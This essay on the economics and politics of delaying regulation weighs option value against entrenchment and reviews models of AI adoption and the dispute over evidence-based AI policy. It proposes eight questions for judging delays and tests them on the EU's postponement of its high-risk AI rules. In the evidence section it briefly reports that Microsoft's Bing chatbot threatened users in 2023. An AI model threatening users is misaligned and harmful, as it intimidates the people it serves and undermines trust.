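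Suppose the government has only an even chance of learning the truth by period two. If it learns nothing, it adopts the rule anyway, for a gain of 10. Waiting is then worth 0.5 × 28 + 0.5 × 10 = 19, slightly less than acting at once. With these figures, waiting is better only if the chance of learning the truth is above about 56%.

If the government can withdraw the rule, adopting it now is worth 38. The government gains 10 in the first period and another 28 by keeping the rule after that only if the harm is real. Waiting only gives up the first period's protection.

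Finally, suppose the rule is irrevocable again, but harm in period one would also cause a lasting loss of 50, for instance because people lose jobs they cannot get back. Adopting now prevents a further expected loss of 0.4 × 50 = 20, which brings its value to 40. Any lasting loss above 20 would make adopting now the better choice.

| Situation | Adopt now | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Irrevocable rule, truth certain to emerge | 20 | 28 |
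| Irrevocable rule, even chance that it emerges | 20 | 19 |
| Rule can be withdrawn, truth certain to emerge | 38 | 28 |
| Irrevocable rule, truth certain to emerge, early harm leaves a lasting loss | 40 | 28 |

*On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) explains that people can use "option value" to mean different quantities. Arrow and Fisher's version measures what learning adds if the government waits. In the first row of the table, this is 28 − 10 = 18, because waiting without learning would be worth 10. Dixit and Pindyck's version measures the net gain from being able to wait, which is 28 − 20 = 8. The two figures differ by 10, the value of the protection lost in period one, so anyone who quotes 18 as the benefit of delay leaves out that loss.

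Climate policy involves the same trade-off. According to *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), waiting can be best when scientists learn fast and the climate changes slowly, while slow learning and the risk of reaching a tipping point soon favour early action.

A rule can also be valuable for what people learn from it. In the earlier case with an even chance of learning the truth, the best choice is to adopt the irrevocable rule now, for 20. If making companies report incidents raised that chance to certainty, the government could wait and expect 28. Incident reporting would therefore be worth up to 8 even if it prevented no harm by itself, but only if it started in period one, because reports that arrive after the decision cannot improve it.

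This makes delay hardest to justify for disclosure and incident reporting rules. A lack of evidence may be a reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to start collecting reports. A government might still have another reason to delay, such as having no agency to read the reports. In Gilabert's terms, ignorance is a soft constraint, and a party that cites it to justify delay has a duty to reduce it.

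### Easy to change or easy to understand

The example assumes that a government can regulate as easily in period two as in period one. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why it often cannot. When a technology is new, it is easy to change, but people cannot foresee its harms. By the time the harms are obvious, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. This is now called the Collingridge dilemma, and cities built around the car are a familiar example.

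Entrenchment quickly reduces the value of waiting. If the same rule would cost 60 in period two because companies would have to rebuild products already in use, waiting is worth only 0.4 × (100 − 60) = 16, even with perfect knowledge.

Politics can have the same effect. *Regulating AI* (Callander 2025) describes regulation as a race between policymakers and the new interest group that forms as firms enter the market and build an industry around the technology. Suppose there is a 30% chance that this industry will be strong enough by period two to block the rule. Waiting is then worth 0.7 × 28 = 19.6, just under the value of acting now. Heyrick similarly warned that public feeling about abolition would fade during a delay.

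Collingridge recommended making decisions that people can easily correct if they turn out to be wrong, because he did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. American policy on genetic engineering worked roughly this way. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health issued strict guidelines for federally funded experiments that combined genes from different organisms, and it relaxed them within a few years as the feared accidents did not happen. Researchers lost some time, but the guidelines protected the public while scientists were still unsure of the danger.

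### What formal models of AI regulation find

Several economists have modelled how fast society should take up a technology that may turn out to be dangerous. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine an economy whose sectors can each switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, and some sectors that have switched will be unable to switch back. A sector should adopt it once

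yearly gain > μ × λ × η × lifetime loss if the sector is stuck

Here μ is the current probability that the technology is the disastrous kind, λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster would strike if it is, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster lowers μ. In the numerical example, μ starts at 20%, a disastrous technology would take 20 years on average to cause a disaster, and η is one half. After 20 years without a disaster, μ has fallen to about 8%.

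In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the best policy is to adopt gradually, starting with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage. If the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, full adoption takes about 40 years. If it grows 1.8 points faster, adoption takes almost 60, because they assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Faster growth also puts more of the benefits in the distant future, so a short delay sacrifices relatively little. When potential damage is small, faster growth speeds up adoption.

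Those decades depend heavily on the assumption that a disaster would take 20 years on average to show itself. If the average were two years and everything else stayed the same, the formula would give about 12 years for the slower-growing technology instead of about 40. Acemoglu and Lensman say that their conclusions depend on their assumptions and that the true values are hugely uncertain.

In the model, companies adopt the technology too fast because they bear only part of the harm, so slowing adoption requires a tax or a rule, such as a temporary ban in the most dangerous sectors. People who say society should wait for evidence about AI may therefore be arguing for regulating it now, which is the opposite of what AEI recommends.

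Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that society learns at the same speed however little it uses the technology. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) shows that this assumption greatly affects how fast society should adopt AI. Suppose an AI system brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, but there is a 60% chance that it is harmful and also causes damage of 2 in each. Without learning, nobody should use it, because the expected result is 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 a period. But if using it in the first period reveals whether it is harmful, and people can then stop, they expect to lose 0.2 in the first period and gain 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 in the second, so trying it is worthwhile.

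Gans examines how the prospect of learning more about a technology should change the initial speed of adoption. In this analysis, an optimist is someone who would adopt the technology even without expecting to learn more.

| How people learn about harm | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| By using the technology | Adopt faster | Optimists slow down; moderate pessimists speed up |
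| In the laboratory | No change | Optimists slow down; pessimists do not change |

The worked example also assumes that the government can learn the truth while the rule is in force, which is why a rule that can be withdrawn was worth 38. If the rule keeps the system off the market and only use would reveal the harm, the government learns nothing and gains only 20, so waiting becomes the better choice.

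Gans thinks laboratory testing works well for products that behave the same way outside the laboratory, as drugs mostly do, and less well for products such as social media, where people change their behaviour in response. That is a good argument for letting schools try AI tutors, but it does not justify releasing a model to the public to find out whether it helps people build biological weapons, because that harm cannot be reversed and laboratory tests can reveal some of the danger.

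A limited trial lets people learn from a system's use without exposing everyone to it. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) recommend that a regulator either allow a release or first require a test on a small group of users, then use the results to approve or withdraw the system. They assume that developers are more optimistic about risk than the rest of society and that regulators cannot observe what developers believe. Under these assumptions, taxes on expected harm fail because the regulator cannot tell how a developer will respond. Their real-world example of a limited trial is Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to give only selected users access to its Claude Mythos model.

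Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model a technology that people learn about both by using it and as time passes. They assume that nobody can scale the technology back down and that the firm knows at least as much as the regulator but cares less about the harm or gains more from success. Under these assumptions, the policy with the best worst-case result is an adaptive speed limit, in which the regulator caps how far the technology may expand and adjusts the cap as evidence arrives. In a version of the model with a finite number of technology levels, it is also the only one of the policies with that worst-case result that the regulator would never have a reason to abandon partway. That property could help legislators who keep moving their own deadlines. However, the result assumes that the regulator can enforce a hard cap, which would be difficult for a country whose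 companies can move their computers abroad.

Waiting may give researchers time to make AI safer, as well as to learn how dangerous it is. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) studies a regulator who wants to limit the monthly risk of catastrophe without delaying any stage of development by more than 12 months. In Gan's main scenario, safety research has to halve the danger nearly six times before the most advanced model meets the limit. This would take about 17 months even if a company devoted all its computing power to safety.

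The regulator can keep both promises only if safety research is productive enough, and nobody has measured how productive it is. In the scenario, a policy that puts safety research first cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, even when research is only about 70% as productive as assumed. These percentages come from forecasters' judgments, so they are not estimates of the real danger. The more useful finding is that a pause has little value unless somebody uses it for research that works. A company that asks for an extra year to make its model safe should therefore be able to say how many people will work on the problem.

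### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

When Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he said that regulation must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Members of Congress who opposed the bill had complained that there was little scientific evidence that advanced models could cause mass casualties. Rishi Bommasani, a computer scientist at Stanford, and sixteen co-authors took a more qualified position that year, calling for a high standard of evidence for "highly committal policy" and more research on risks and possible responses.

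The worked example illustrates the case for such a standard. A government should hesitate to adopt a costly rule that nobody can withdraw if the government has little evidence to go on. A rule aimed at the wrong danger also uses up inspectors' time and political support that a better rule would need.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell reply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that requiring strong evidence before regulating can keep people from ever gathering it. The companies that would face the rules hold much of this evidence. In 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users, and the company fixed the problem without publishing an account of what had gone wrong. Lawyers advise businesses not to write down the dangers they find, because the documents could help someone sue them. Some harms are also harder to measure. Researchers can easily count a chatbot's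 openly racist statements, but they may miss subtler bias in the words it associates with different groups.

Casper and colleagues point out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies spent decades trying to avoid regulation by calling for more research. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later called the demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay".

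The tobacco comparison is only partly fair. By 1965, when a doctor told Congress to wait for better evidence, researchers had linked smoking to lung cancer in many large studies. The evidence that AI could cause a catastrophe is much weaker, and people who ask for more of it may sincerely want to know. The comparison fits better where researchers have already documented the harm, as with biased hiring software. Casper and colleagues add that Bommasani's article did not list five co-authors' ties to AI companies. Readers should know about such ties, but the ties do not make the argument wrong.

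*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* distinguishes substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they do it. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule. But they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing evidence. They list fifteen process rules, including registration of the largest models, independent risk assessments, protection for whistleblowers and incident reporting. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine and Britain one.

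Companies may object that the paperwork would be a burden. Casper and colleagues reply that the largest developers have already promised to do the most demanding parts. That is a fair answer to those developers, but a small company may have promised nothing, so thresholds based on a model's cost or computing power are important. Companies may also object that disclosure will lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded legislators, which is the purpose of evidence-based policy. They are largely right, but a company that reports its accidents can look more dangerous than one that hides them, so reporting rules need some way to detect unreported accidents.

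A few items on the list do more than collect evidence. For example, letting courts compare a company's safety records with those of its competitors would affect who pays damages. Delaying that rule until judges know what good practice looks like would be easier to defend than delaying a duty to report incidents.

The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Newsom commissioned after his veto, brought the two sides closer together in June 2025. Bommasani was one of its lead writers. The report argued for evidence-based policy but counted modelling, simulation and historical comparison as evidence, along with observed harm. It also recommended transparency, outside testing, whistleblower protection and incident reporting, most of which are on Casper and colleagues' list. California has since put several of these ideas into law. The two sides still disagree, mainly about how much proof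 a substantive rule needs.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that estimates of the probability of catastrophe from very advanced AI mean little because there are no past cases to calibrate them. If they are right, nobody can supply the 0.4 in the worked example, but the choice there does not require an exact figure. If the truth is certain to emerge, waiting is better than an irrevocable rule whenever the probability of harm is below about 46%, while a rule that can be withdrawn is worth adopting now whenever that probability is above 30%. A government that refuses to estimate the probability at all has no basis for saying that waiting is the cautious choice.

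### What a year of delay means at the current pace

The length of a "period" depends on how fast the technology changes. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid human professionals to do, and counted how often the agent's work was at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3%.

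That is a sixteenfold increase in about thirteen months, which is shorter than the European Union's sixteen-month postponement of its rules for AI in sensitive areas. The index measures useful work, so the danger has not necessarily grown by the same factor. But a system that can complete two in five paid projects will be used in many more workplaces than one that fails nearly all of them, so more people will be exposed to its mistakes.

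Rapid AI progress strengthens the case against waiting when it increases the harm done during the wait. Suppose the possible harm in period one of the worked example is 150 instead of 100. Adopting the irrevocable rule now is then worth (0.4 × 150 − 30) + 10 = 40, while waiting is still worth 28. A larger harm in period two alone would not change the comparison, because a government that waited and learned the harm was real would have the rule in force by then. A legislature that decides to postpone a rule by looking at last year's systems may therefore underestimate the harm people will face during the wait.

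Evidence about AI also goes out of date. A careful two-year study of AI agents that began in October 2025 would describe systems that hardly anyone still used by the time it was published. Companies could truthfully say that the results did not apply to their current products, and a government that insisted on up-to-date proof would have to start again. OSHA at least did not have this problem with chromium, because its effects on the lungs do not change from year to year.

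The same speed is a serious argument against writing detailed rules early. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, its draft had no rules specifically for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and legislators had to add a chapter on such models. In the worked example, suppose AI changes so much that a rule written now would prevent only half the harm in period two. The rule would gain 10 in period one and lose 10 in period two (0.4 × 50 − 30), for a net gain of zero. A government that waited and then wrote an effective rule would gain 28.

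But if the government could replace the outdated rule, it would keep the first period's gain of 10 and add the 28. Rapid change is therefore a stronger argument for easily revised rules than for no rules. Duties to report incidents and publish test results also tend to stay useful longer than technical specifications, since they can apply to whatever systems companies are selling. A legislature could let an agency update the testing methods every year but require a new law to suspend the duty to test.

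## Which questions separate a principled delay from stalling?

OSHA had a reason each time it postponed its chromium rule, and until December 2001 it also had a new date. Anyone who checked only for those two things would have approved nearly every postponement. The tests from philosophy, law and economics fill gaps in one another, and together they give eight questions to ask about any delay.

### The eight questions

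1. **Does the party still acknowledge the obligation, with its content intact?** Kant let a state postpone a duty but not put it off for ever. A good answer is an amendment that changes the date and nothing else. If it also narrows the duty, that part is a partial repeal, and its supporters should defend it on its merits.

2. **Is the constraint specific, and can someone without a stake check it?** In the Clean Air Act of 1970, Congress relied on a study by the National Academy of Sciences as well as the carmakers' own evidence. "No laboratory in the country can run the required test" is a claim that outsiders can check. "Industry needs more time" is too vague to check, and a lobbyist could say it about any rule.

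3. **Did the party citing the constraint create it, or could that party remove it?** This question comes from Cohen's kidnapper and from the Little Rock case, in which state officials had helped to cause the turmoil that the school board cited. A ministry whose testing laboratory burned down has a good answer. A ministry that never advertised its inspectors' jobs has a bad one, and can ask only for the time it now takes to fill them.

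4. **Is there funded work, with milestones, to remove the constraint?** Gilabert's dynamic duties require such work, and human rights law requires measurable progress. A good answer includes a budget, staff and dates that outsiders can compare with results. A committee that "continues to monitor developments" is a bad answer.

5. **Do the parts that are feasible now apply now?** South Africa's Constitutional Court let doctors at prepared hospitals prescribe nevirapine while other hospitals caught up. Similarly, the lack of a reliable test for bias is no reason to postpone a duty to tell job applicants that software is assessing them.

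6. **Does the delay end by itself, and what happens if the work is late?** *Brown II* had no final date, whereas Pennsylvania's abolition act freed people on their 28th birthdays without another vote. The best answer is a date plus a fallback in case the preparations are late. "Until further notice" is the worst. According to Brookings' *How the Trump administration can legally delay Obama-era regulations*, American courts are likely to treat an agency's indefinite postponement of a rule as equivalent to repealing it.

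7. **Who bears the risk meanwhile, and can anyone undo the harm?** The TRAC factors give extra weight to health, and the economics of option value gives extra weight to losses that nobody can reverse. A delay is easier to defend if the people who want it also bear its risks, or if money can make up for the harm. It is hardest to defend when others suffer lasting harm, as workers exposed to chromium did.

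8. **Has the date moved before?** King distrusted the word "wait" because of what had followed it in the past. A first postponement says little about a party's reliability. A third one for the same reason suggests that nobody is doing the work. It is also a bad sign if a new reason appears as soon as the old one has gone, as happened with chromium after 2000.

A delay is stalling if no real constraint requires it or if nobody is working to remove that constraint, however good the other answers are. The answers therefore should not be added up into a score. The party asking for time should have to prove more when the harm is irreversible and falls on others. If a party has repeatedly postponed its deadlines, that is a reason to doubt its other promises.

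### Three delays with known outcomes

The table applies the questions to the 1973 suspension of American car emission limits, OSHA's chromium rule as it stood in early 2002, and the apprenticeship Britain imposed on freed people in 1834.

| | Car emissions | Chromium | Apprenticeship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obligation intact? | Yes | In words, but with no date | Yes |
| Constraint open to checking? | Yes, almost no test cars met the limits | Yes, and a study had removed most of it | No specific constraint |
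| Self-made? | Perhaps partly | Partly, through OSHA's priorities | Yes, slavery caused any unreadiness |
| Funded work? | Yes, on catalytic converters | Little sign of it | Very little |
| Feasible parts in force? | Yes, as interim limits | No | Only freedom for children under six |
| Ends by itself? | Yes, after a year | No | Yes, in 1838 and 1840 |
| Who bore the risk? | People breathing dirtier air | Workers, from lung cancer | Apprentices, who lost years of freedom |
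| Date moved before? | No | Ten times | No |
| Outcome | Converters in 1975, full limits by 1981 | Rule in 2006, after a court set deadlines | Ended early, in 1838 |

Apprenticeship shows why a fixed end date is not enough to make a delay principled. Parliament set dates and did not postpone them, but no real constraint required the freed people to work unpaid for their former owners. The 1973 suspension does well on nearly every question, though the later delays would do worse because the date had already moved.

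### Judging a delay by its rhetoric

A quicker method is to listen for familiar excuses. In *Discourses of climate delay*, Lamb, Mattioli and colleagues (2020) describe twelve arguments people use to justify doing little about climate change while accepting that it is real. They drew up a first list from their own knowledge as social scientists who study the subject, then refined it using testimony to the Massachusetts legislature and media reports from Germany, Britain, Norway and the United States. They sort the arguments by what the speaker denies.

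| What the speaker denies | Arguments |
|---|---|
| That we are responsible for acting | Consumers should change their habits; other countries emit more; others would take advantage of our cuts |
| That we need large changes | New technology will solve the problem; fossil fuel companies are part of the solution; we already have ambitious targets; incentives are enough without restrictions |
| That action is worth its cost | Poorer people would pay for it; living standards would collapse; the public would turn against anything ambitious |
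| That action can still succeed | Society cannot change that much; it is already too late |

Most of these apply easily to AI. Companies say they already have voluntary safety frameworks, and governments say their rivals will not regulate.

Such statements are sometimes true, and Lamb and colleagues acknowledge that the arguments often contain partial truths and that people may make them in good faith. They think an argument becomes one of delay when it misrepresents the problem, sets people against one another or implies that action is impossible. A listener therefore needs to know more than what the speaker said. For example, pointing to ambitious targets is an excuse if no policies back them up, and the listener can only find that out by checking the government's record.

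For example, OSHA could reasonably argue in 1998 that the science on chromium was unsettled, but by 2002, after the Johns Hopkins study, that argument was an excuse.

The same argument can also be a good reason for delaying one rule and an excuse for delaying another. In one of the typology's examples, the British politician Nigel Farage objected to closing aluminium smelters in a country that produced 1.8% of the world's carbon dioxide. A small country could similarly say that its law will not slow the worldwide development of dangerous AI models. That is a fair reason to seek a treaty first, but not to postpone a rule against biased hiring software, which would protect local applicants whatever other countries do.

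Judging by rhetoric also misses people who stall while voicing support for a reform, or who delay it by demanding too much. Stern (2020) points out in *Well-meaning discourses of climate delay* that supporters of climate action can hold it up themselves, for instance by insisting on transformational change and rejecting smaller steps. In AI policy, a campaigner who opposes an incident-reporting bill because it falls short of a licensing system may help prevent either from becoming law.

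The typology is more useful for deciding what to ask. A minister who says that rivals will not follow, for example, should be able to say what the government has proposed to them.

### A tax that never started

The Affordable Care Act, the 2010 American health reform, included a 40% tax on the value of employer health plans above a set threshold. It became known as the "Cadillac tax" because it targeted the most generous plans. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Excise Tax on High-Cost Employer-Sponsored Health Coverage* (2015), Congress wanted the tax to help pay for the reform and slow the growth of health costs. A Senate committee's draft would have started the tax in 2013 and raised about $201 billion by 2019. Just before passing the reform, Congress moved the start to 2018 and increased the thresholds, which reduced the expected revenue over the same period to $32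 billion.

Congress then postponed the tax to 2020 (Congressional Research Service, *Excise Tax on High-Cost Employer-Sponsored Health Coverage*, 2016), and later to 2022. In July 2019 a bipartisan group of health economists urged the Senate to keep it, in a letter that the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities published as *Statement From Health Economists and Policy Analysts About Excise Tax on High-Cost* (2019). The president signed its repeal on 20 December (National Law Review, *“Cadillac Tax” on High-Cost Group Health Plans Repealed*, 2019).

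Employers, executives and unions disliked the tax. The Tax Policy Center's *Repealing the ACA’s Excise Taxes Benefits Middle- and Upper-Middle Income Households More* cites an official projection that repealing it would cost the government $197 billion over ten years. Two related taxes, on health insurers and medical devices, did take effect, but Congress suspended them for several years and repealed them in the same 2019 law.

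Asking the eight questions would have given some warning before the first postponement. Critics in 2015 said the tax was unfair to employers with older workers and to union members who had accepted lower wages for better health benefits. They were objecting to the tax itself rather than to problems with collecting it, so two more years would not have resolved their objections.

### An ID rule that did

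The REAL ID Act of 2005 set security standards for the driving licences and identity cards that American states issue. Federal agencies would eventually refuse state cards that didn't meet the standards at airport checkpoints and some government buildings. The first deadline was May 2008. By 2009 at least 25 states had passed laws opposing the Act, and the Department of Homeland Security had extended the deadline to 2011, according to Fox News' *Real ID deadline nears, lawmakers warn of privacy concerns*. StateScoop's *Real ID enforcement delayed again after pandemic-era backlogs* lists three later extensions, which moved the date for travellers from October 2020 to May 2025.

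Anyone could check that the pandemic was a real constraint. The states, not the federal department that moved the dates, had created the earlier constraint by resisting.

Only about 56% of the cards in circulation met the standard by January 2024, according to the Transportation Security Administration's *Minimum Standards for Driver's Licenses and Identification Cards Acceptable by Federal Agencies* (2025). The agency partly blamed earlier extensions, which had led people to expect another and put off getting a new card. The extensions therefore helped cause the low uptake that justified further extensions.

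This time the government kept the date and began enforcement in May 2025, with warnings and extra screening for air travellers who lacked an accepted document. The Associated Press' *Still don't have a REAL ID?* (2025) reports that the government put compliance at 94% in December 2025, when it announced a $45 fee for such travellers from February 2026. Travellers can also use a passport, so that figure is not directly comparable with the earlier 56%, but it suggests that people had been able to comply for some time and had lacked a reason to hurry.

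### How often do postponed laws take effect?

No one seems to have collected systematic data on what share of postponed laws eventually take effect, or on whether the reason for a delay predicts the outcome. The available counts cover narrower questions.

When George W. Bush became president in 2001, his administration postponed 90 rules that the previous one had completed. A year later, 67 appeared to have taken effect after a single 60-day delay and eight after a longer one, while 15 had not taken effect, according to GAO's *Delay of Rule Effective Dates* (2002), a report by Congress's auditors. This record is fairly reassuring about short pauses in which a new government reads its predecessor's rules, but it is much less informative about a legislature that postpones its own law by a year or more.

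Febrizio and Liu (2021), in *The Frequency of Regulatory Suspensions in the 21st Century*, counted 264 such postponements in roughly the first hundred days of four presidencies, from Bush to Biden. At least 37 rules were postponed more than once by the same president. Febrizio and Liu left the question of what finally happened to the rules to later research.

In Britain, ministers often decide when an Act of Parliament takes effect. The Hansard Society, which studies Parliament, cites an estimate that 480 Acts passed between 1960 and 2020 contain at least one provision that has never come fully into force. One example is a cap on what people pay for their own care, which successive governments delayed, redesigned and finally abandoned, though it is still on the statute book. The estimate does not distinguish provisions that ministers neglected from those that became unnecessary. A minister's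 answer in Parallel Parliament's *Acts* (2018) confirms that the government does not keep a central list of such provisions.

### Ways to make a delay end

A fixed date is the simplest device, but it is weaker than it looks. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* reports several studies finding that American agencies miss congressional deadlines much more often than they meet them. On average, a deadline speeds up a rule by only a few months.

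A trigger ties the start date to a condition, as the European Commission proposed for the high-risk AI rules. Its proposal also set a latest possible date, which limits how long whoever controls the condition can delay the rules.

Interim duties protect people during the wait, as the looser emission limits did in 1973. For example, until there is a standard test for hiring software, a law could require each company to publish whatever tests it has run. Companies that found this awkward would have a reason to help finish the standard.

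Governments can also keep a rule's start date and phase in the penalties, as the United States did with REAL ID. The Transportation Security Administration preferred this to another extension because federal agencies that were ready could enforce the rule at once, while an extension would probably have led them to wait. Other agencies could phase in enforcement until May 2027 at the latest if they published their plans. The Transportation Security Administration also explained why it chose two years, with a care that few governments take when they ask for more time. Many people show identification only once or twice a year, so a one-year phase might end before they had received a warning and replaced their card. With more than two years, people would have less reason to hurry.

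The strongest device is a "hammer" provision, which imposes a default if an agency misses its deadline. The Congressional Research Service gives three examples:

- Under a 1984 law on hazardous waste, certain disposal methods would become illegal if the regulations for them were late.
- Under a 1990 law on food labels, the agency's proposed rules would become final if it did not finish them within 24 months.
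- Another law withheld part of the budget of certain agency offices until the agency issued a rule.

Hammers seem fairly effective at making agencies act without anyone having to sue. But an agency in a hurry may write a bad rule. One case study found that officials neglected other duties, passed decisions down to junior staff and arguably had too little time to resolve some scientific questions.

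It also matters whom the default would hurt. Suppose an AI law bans hiring software if a standards committee misses its deadline. Companies with experts on the committee would have a strong reason to finish on time, but a small company with no seat could lose its product because others were late. A milder default would apply the committee's latest public draft, much as the food-label law did with the proposed rules.

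A default can also favour opponents of a rule. Canada's justice minister lists provisions that are still not in force at least nine years after Parliament passed them. Department of Justice Canada's *Statutes Repeal Act* explains that these provisions lapse at the end of the year they are listed unless the government brings them into force or one house of Parliament votes to keep them. This forces a decision, but a provision's opponents can simply wait for it to lapse. Parliament sometimes keeps provisions from lapsing for decades. The 18 Acts listed in Department of Justice Canada's *2026 Annual Report Statutes Repeal Act* (2026) include one from the 1985 revision of Canada's statutes. They also include a 1998 Act to carry out the nuclear test-ban treaty, where the delay is easier to justify because the treaty has never come into force.

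A legislature can repeal its own hammer provision (a consequence that takes effect automatically if a deadline is missed), but it must hold a vote to do so, which at least gives opponents of the delay a chance to object.

### Objections to the questions

Once people know the questions, they can prepare the answers. A ministry can announce a budget, publish a timetable and appoint a committee without intending to finish anything, and OSHA's succession of target dates shows how easy it is to issue a timetable. Results, such as the number of inspectors at work or the text of a draft standard, are harder to fake. But a well-prepared party can probably get its first postponement on promises alone, because no results are due yet. A second should be harder if someone has kept a record of the promises.

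Legislators may argue that a law could not pass without a delay. This is often true, and a late start agreed for that reason is only a phase-in. But it can be a bad bargain if the delayed part never takes effect. The Affordable Care Act's main insurance subsidies began in 2014, but the tax that was supposed to help pay for them never did. If a legislature offers AI companies protection from lawsuits in return for safety testing, it would do well to start both on the same day.

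The answers can also conflict. A fixed end date is desirable, but sometimes nobody knows how long a technical problem will take to solve. If the date arrives before the solution, the legislature has to either apply a rule that companies cannot follow or postpone it again and lose credibility. A fallback duty makes this choice easier, though it usually protects people less than the intended rule would. Answering these questions also won't settle how much harm to accept in the meantime, because people who agree on all the facts may still disagree about that.

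Finally, people who know an outcome tend to think it was obvious, which psychologists call hindsight bias. When Parliament created apprenticeship in 1833, nobody knew that Antigua and Bermuda would manage without it. The test is also partly circular, because some of its questions came from the cases in the table.

The Cadillac tax and REAL ID are somewhat fairer tests because none of the questions came from them, and the results are mixed. The objections raised in 2015 correctly pointed to trouble for the tax. But anyone who relied on REAL ID's record of moved dates would probably have wrongly predicted another extension in 2025. A better test is possible because Febrizio and Liu have made their data public. Researchers could sample the rules in it and give reviewers only the documents that existed on the day of each postponement. The reviewers would answer the eight questions, and the researchers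 would compare their answers with what happened to each rule.

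## Was the European Union's postponement of its high-risk AI rules principled?

The European Union's written reasons for postponing the AI Act's high-risk rules are largely true, and outsiders can check most of them. But the institutions that gave these reasons had caused many of the problems they cited, and some of the postponed rules did not depend on anything that was missing.

### What moved and what stayed

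Accounts disagree about when the EU adopted the amending law. The European Parliament's research service gives 29 May 2026, but the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) dates Parliament's vote on the final text to 16 June. The Council of the European Union's *Timeline* puts the member states' approval on 29 June. The law is dated 8 July in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, which published it on 24 July. It took effect on 27 July, six days before the main postponed rules would have started.

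| Rules | Original start | Start under the amended Act |
|---|---|---|
| First bans on certain practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with fines a year later | Unchanged |
| Transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged, except that generators already on sale had until 2 December 2026 to mark their output |
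| High-risk systems in listed areas (Annex III of the Act) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| National "sandboxes", where companies test AI under a regulator's supervision | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

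The new ban covers systems built to make such material and systems that foreseeably produce it because their developers have not installed "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The European Union explained in the amending law that safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably work. Legislators did not wait for a technical standard on the subject. The Council added the ban to its position in March 2026, and the ban began to apply less than nine months later.

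The postponed rules apply to companies that supply high-risk systems and organisations that use them. Suppliers must manage risks, train their systems on suitable data, keep technical records, and make their systems accurate, robust and open to human oversight. Users have lighter duties, which include assigning competent people to oversee the systems. Employers must also tell workers before using a system on them, and organisations must tell people when a system from the listed areas makes or helps make a decision about them.

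Some of these duties depend on standards more than others. A company can reasonably ask how accurate a hiring program has to be and how to measure it, but it doesn't need a standard to meet its duties to inform people.

### Who was late

In recital 40 (recitals are the numbered reasons at the start of an EU law), the European Union blamed four delays for endangering the start of the high-risk rules and raising the cost of compliance.

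| What was missing | Who was responsible | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standards | The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, at the Commission's request | Due in April 2025, then August 2025; the first appeared in July 2026 |
| Common specifications, which can stand in for standards | The Commission | Still unavailable when the law changed |
| Guidance | The Commission | Twelve sets of guidelines still in preparation in November 2025 |
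| National authorities | Member states | Many missed the deadline of 2 August 2025 |

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for the standards in May 2023, more than a year before the EU published the Act. The drafters had the final text for about nine months before their first deadline. In June 2025, after they had missed it, the Commission gave them until August, an unrealistic timetable for work of this kind. According to a summary on the Longterm Wiki, the two bodies adopted exceptional measures in October 2025 and aimed to deliver by the last quarter of 2026. One measure lets them publish a draft directly once it has passed a public enquiry vote.

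CEN and CENELEC adopted the first standard, EN 18286, on 12 July 2026. It covers quality management, meaning a company's internal procedures for building and checking AI systems. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as part of a broader suite of standards. Companies could not rely on it immediately, because a standard creates a presumption of compliance only after the Commission publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal. The Commission did so on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. In late October the European Parliament's research service reported that the other standards were still in development.

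The claim about standards is therefore true, but it does not show that compliance was impossible. Harmonised standards are voluntary, so a company can comply without them, but it then has to prove separately that it meets each requirement, and a regulator may disagree. That is a real burden, especially for a small firm without lawyers.

Article 41 of the AI Act also allows the Commission to write common specifications itself if the standards bodies miss their deadline. They had missed two deadlines by the end of August 2025, eleven months before the rules were due to start. Specifications for accuracy or bias are difficult to write, and a hurried version might have been worse than none. Still, the EU lists the lack of common specifications as a reason for delay, when only the Commission, one of its own institutions, could supply them.

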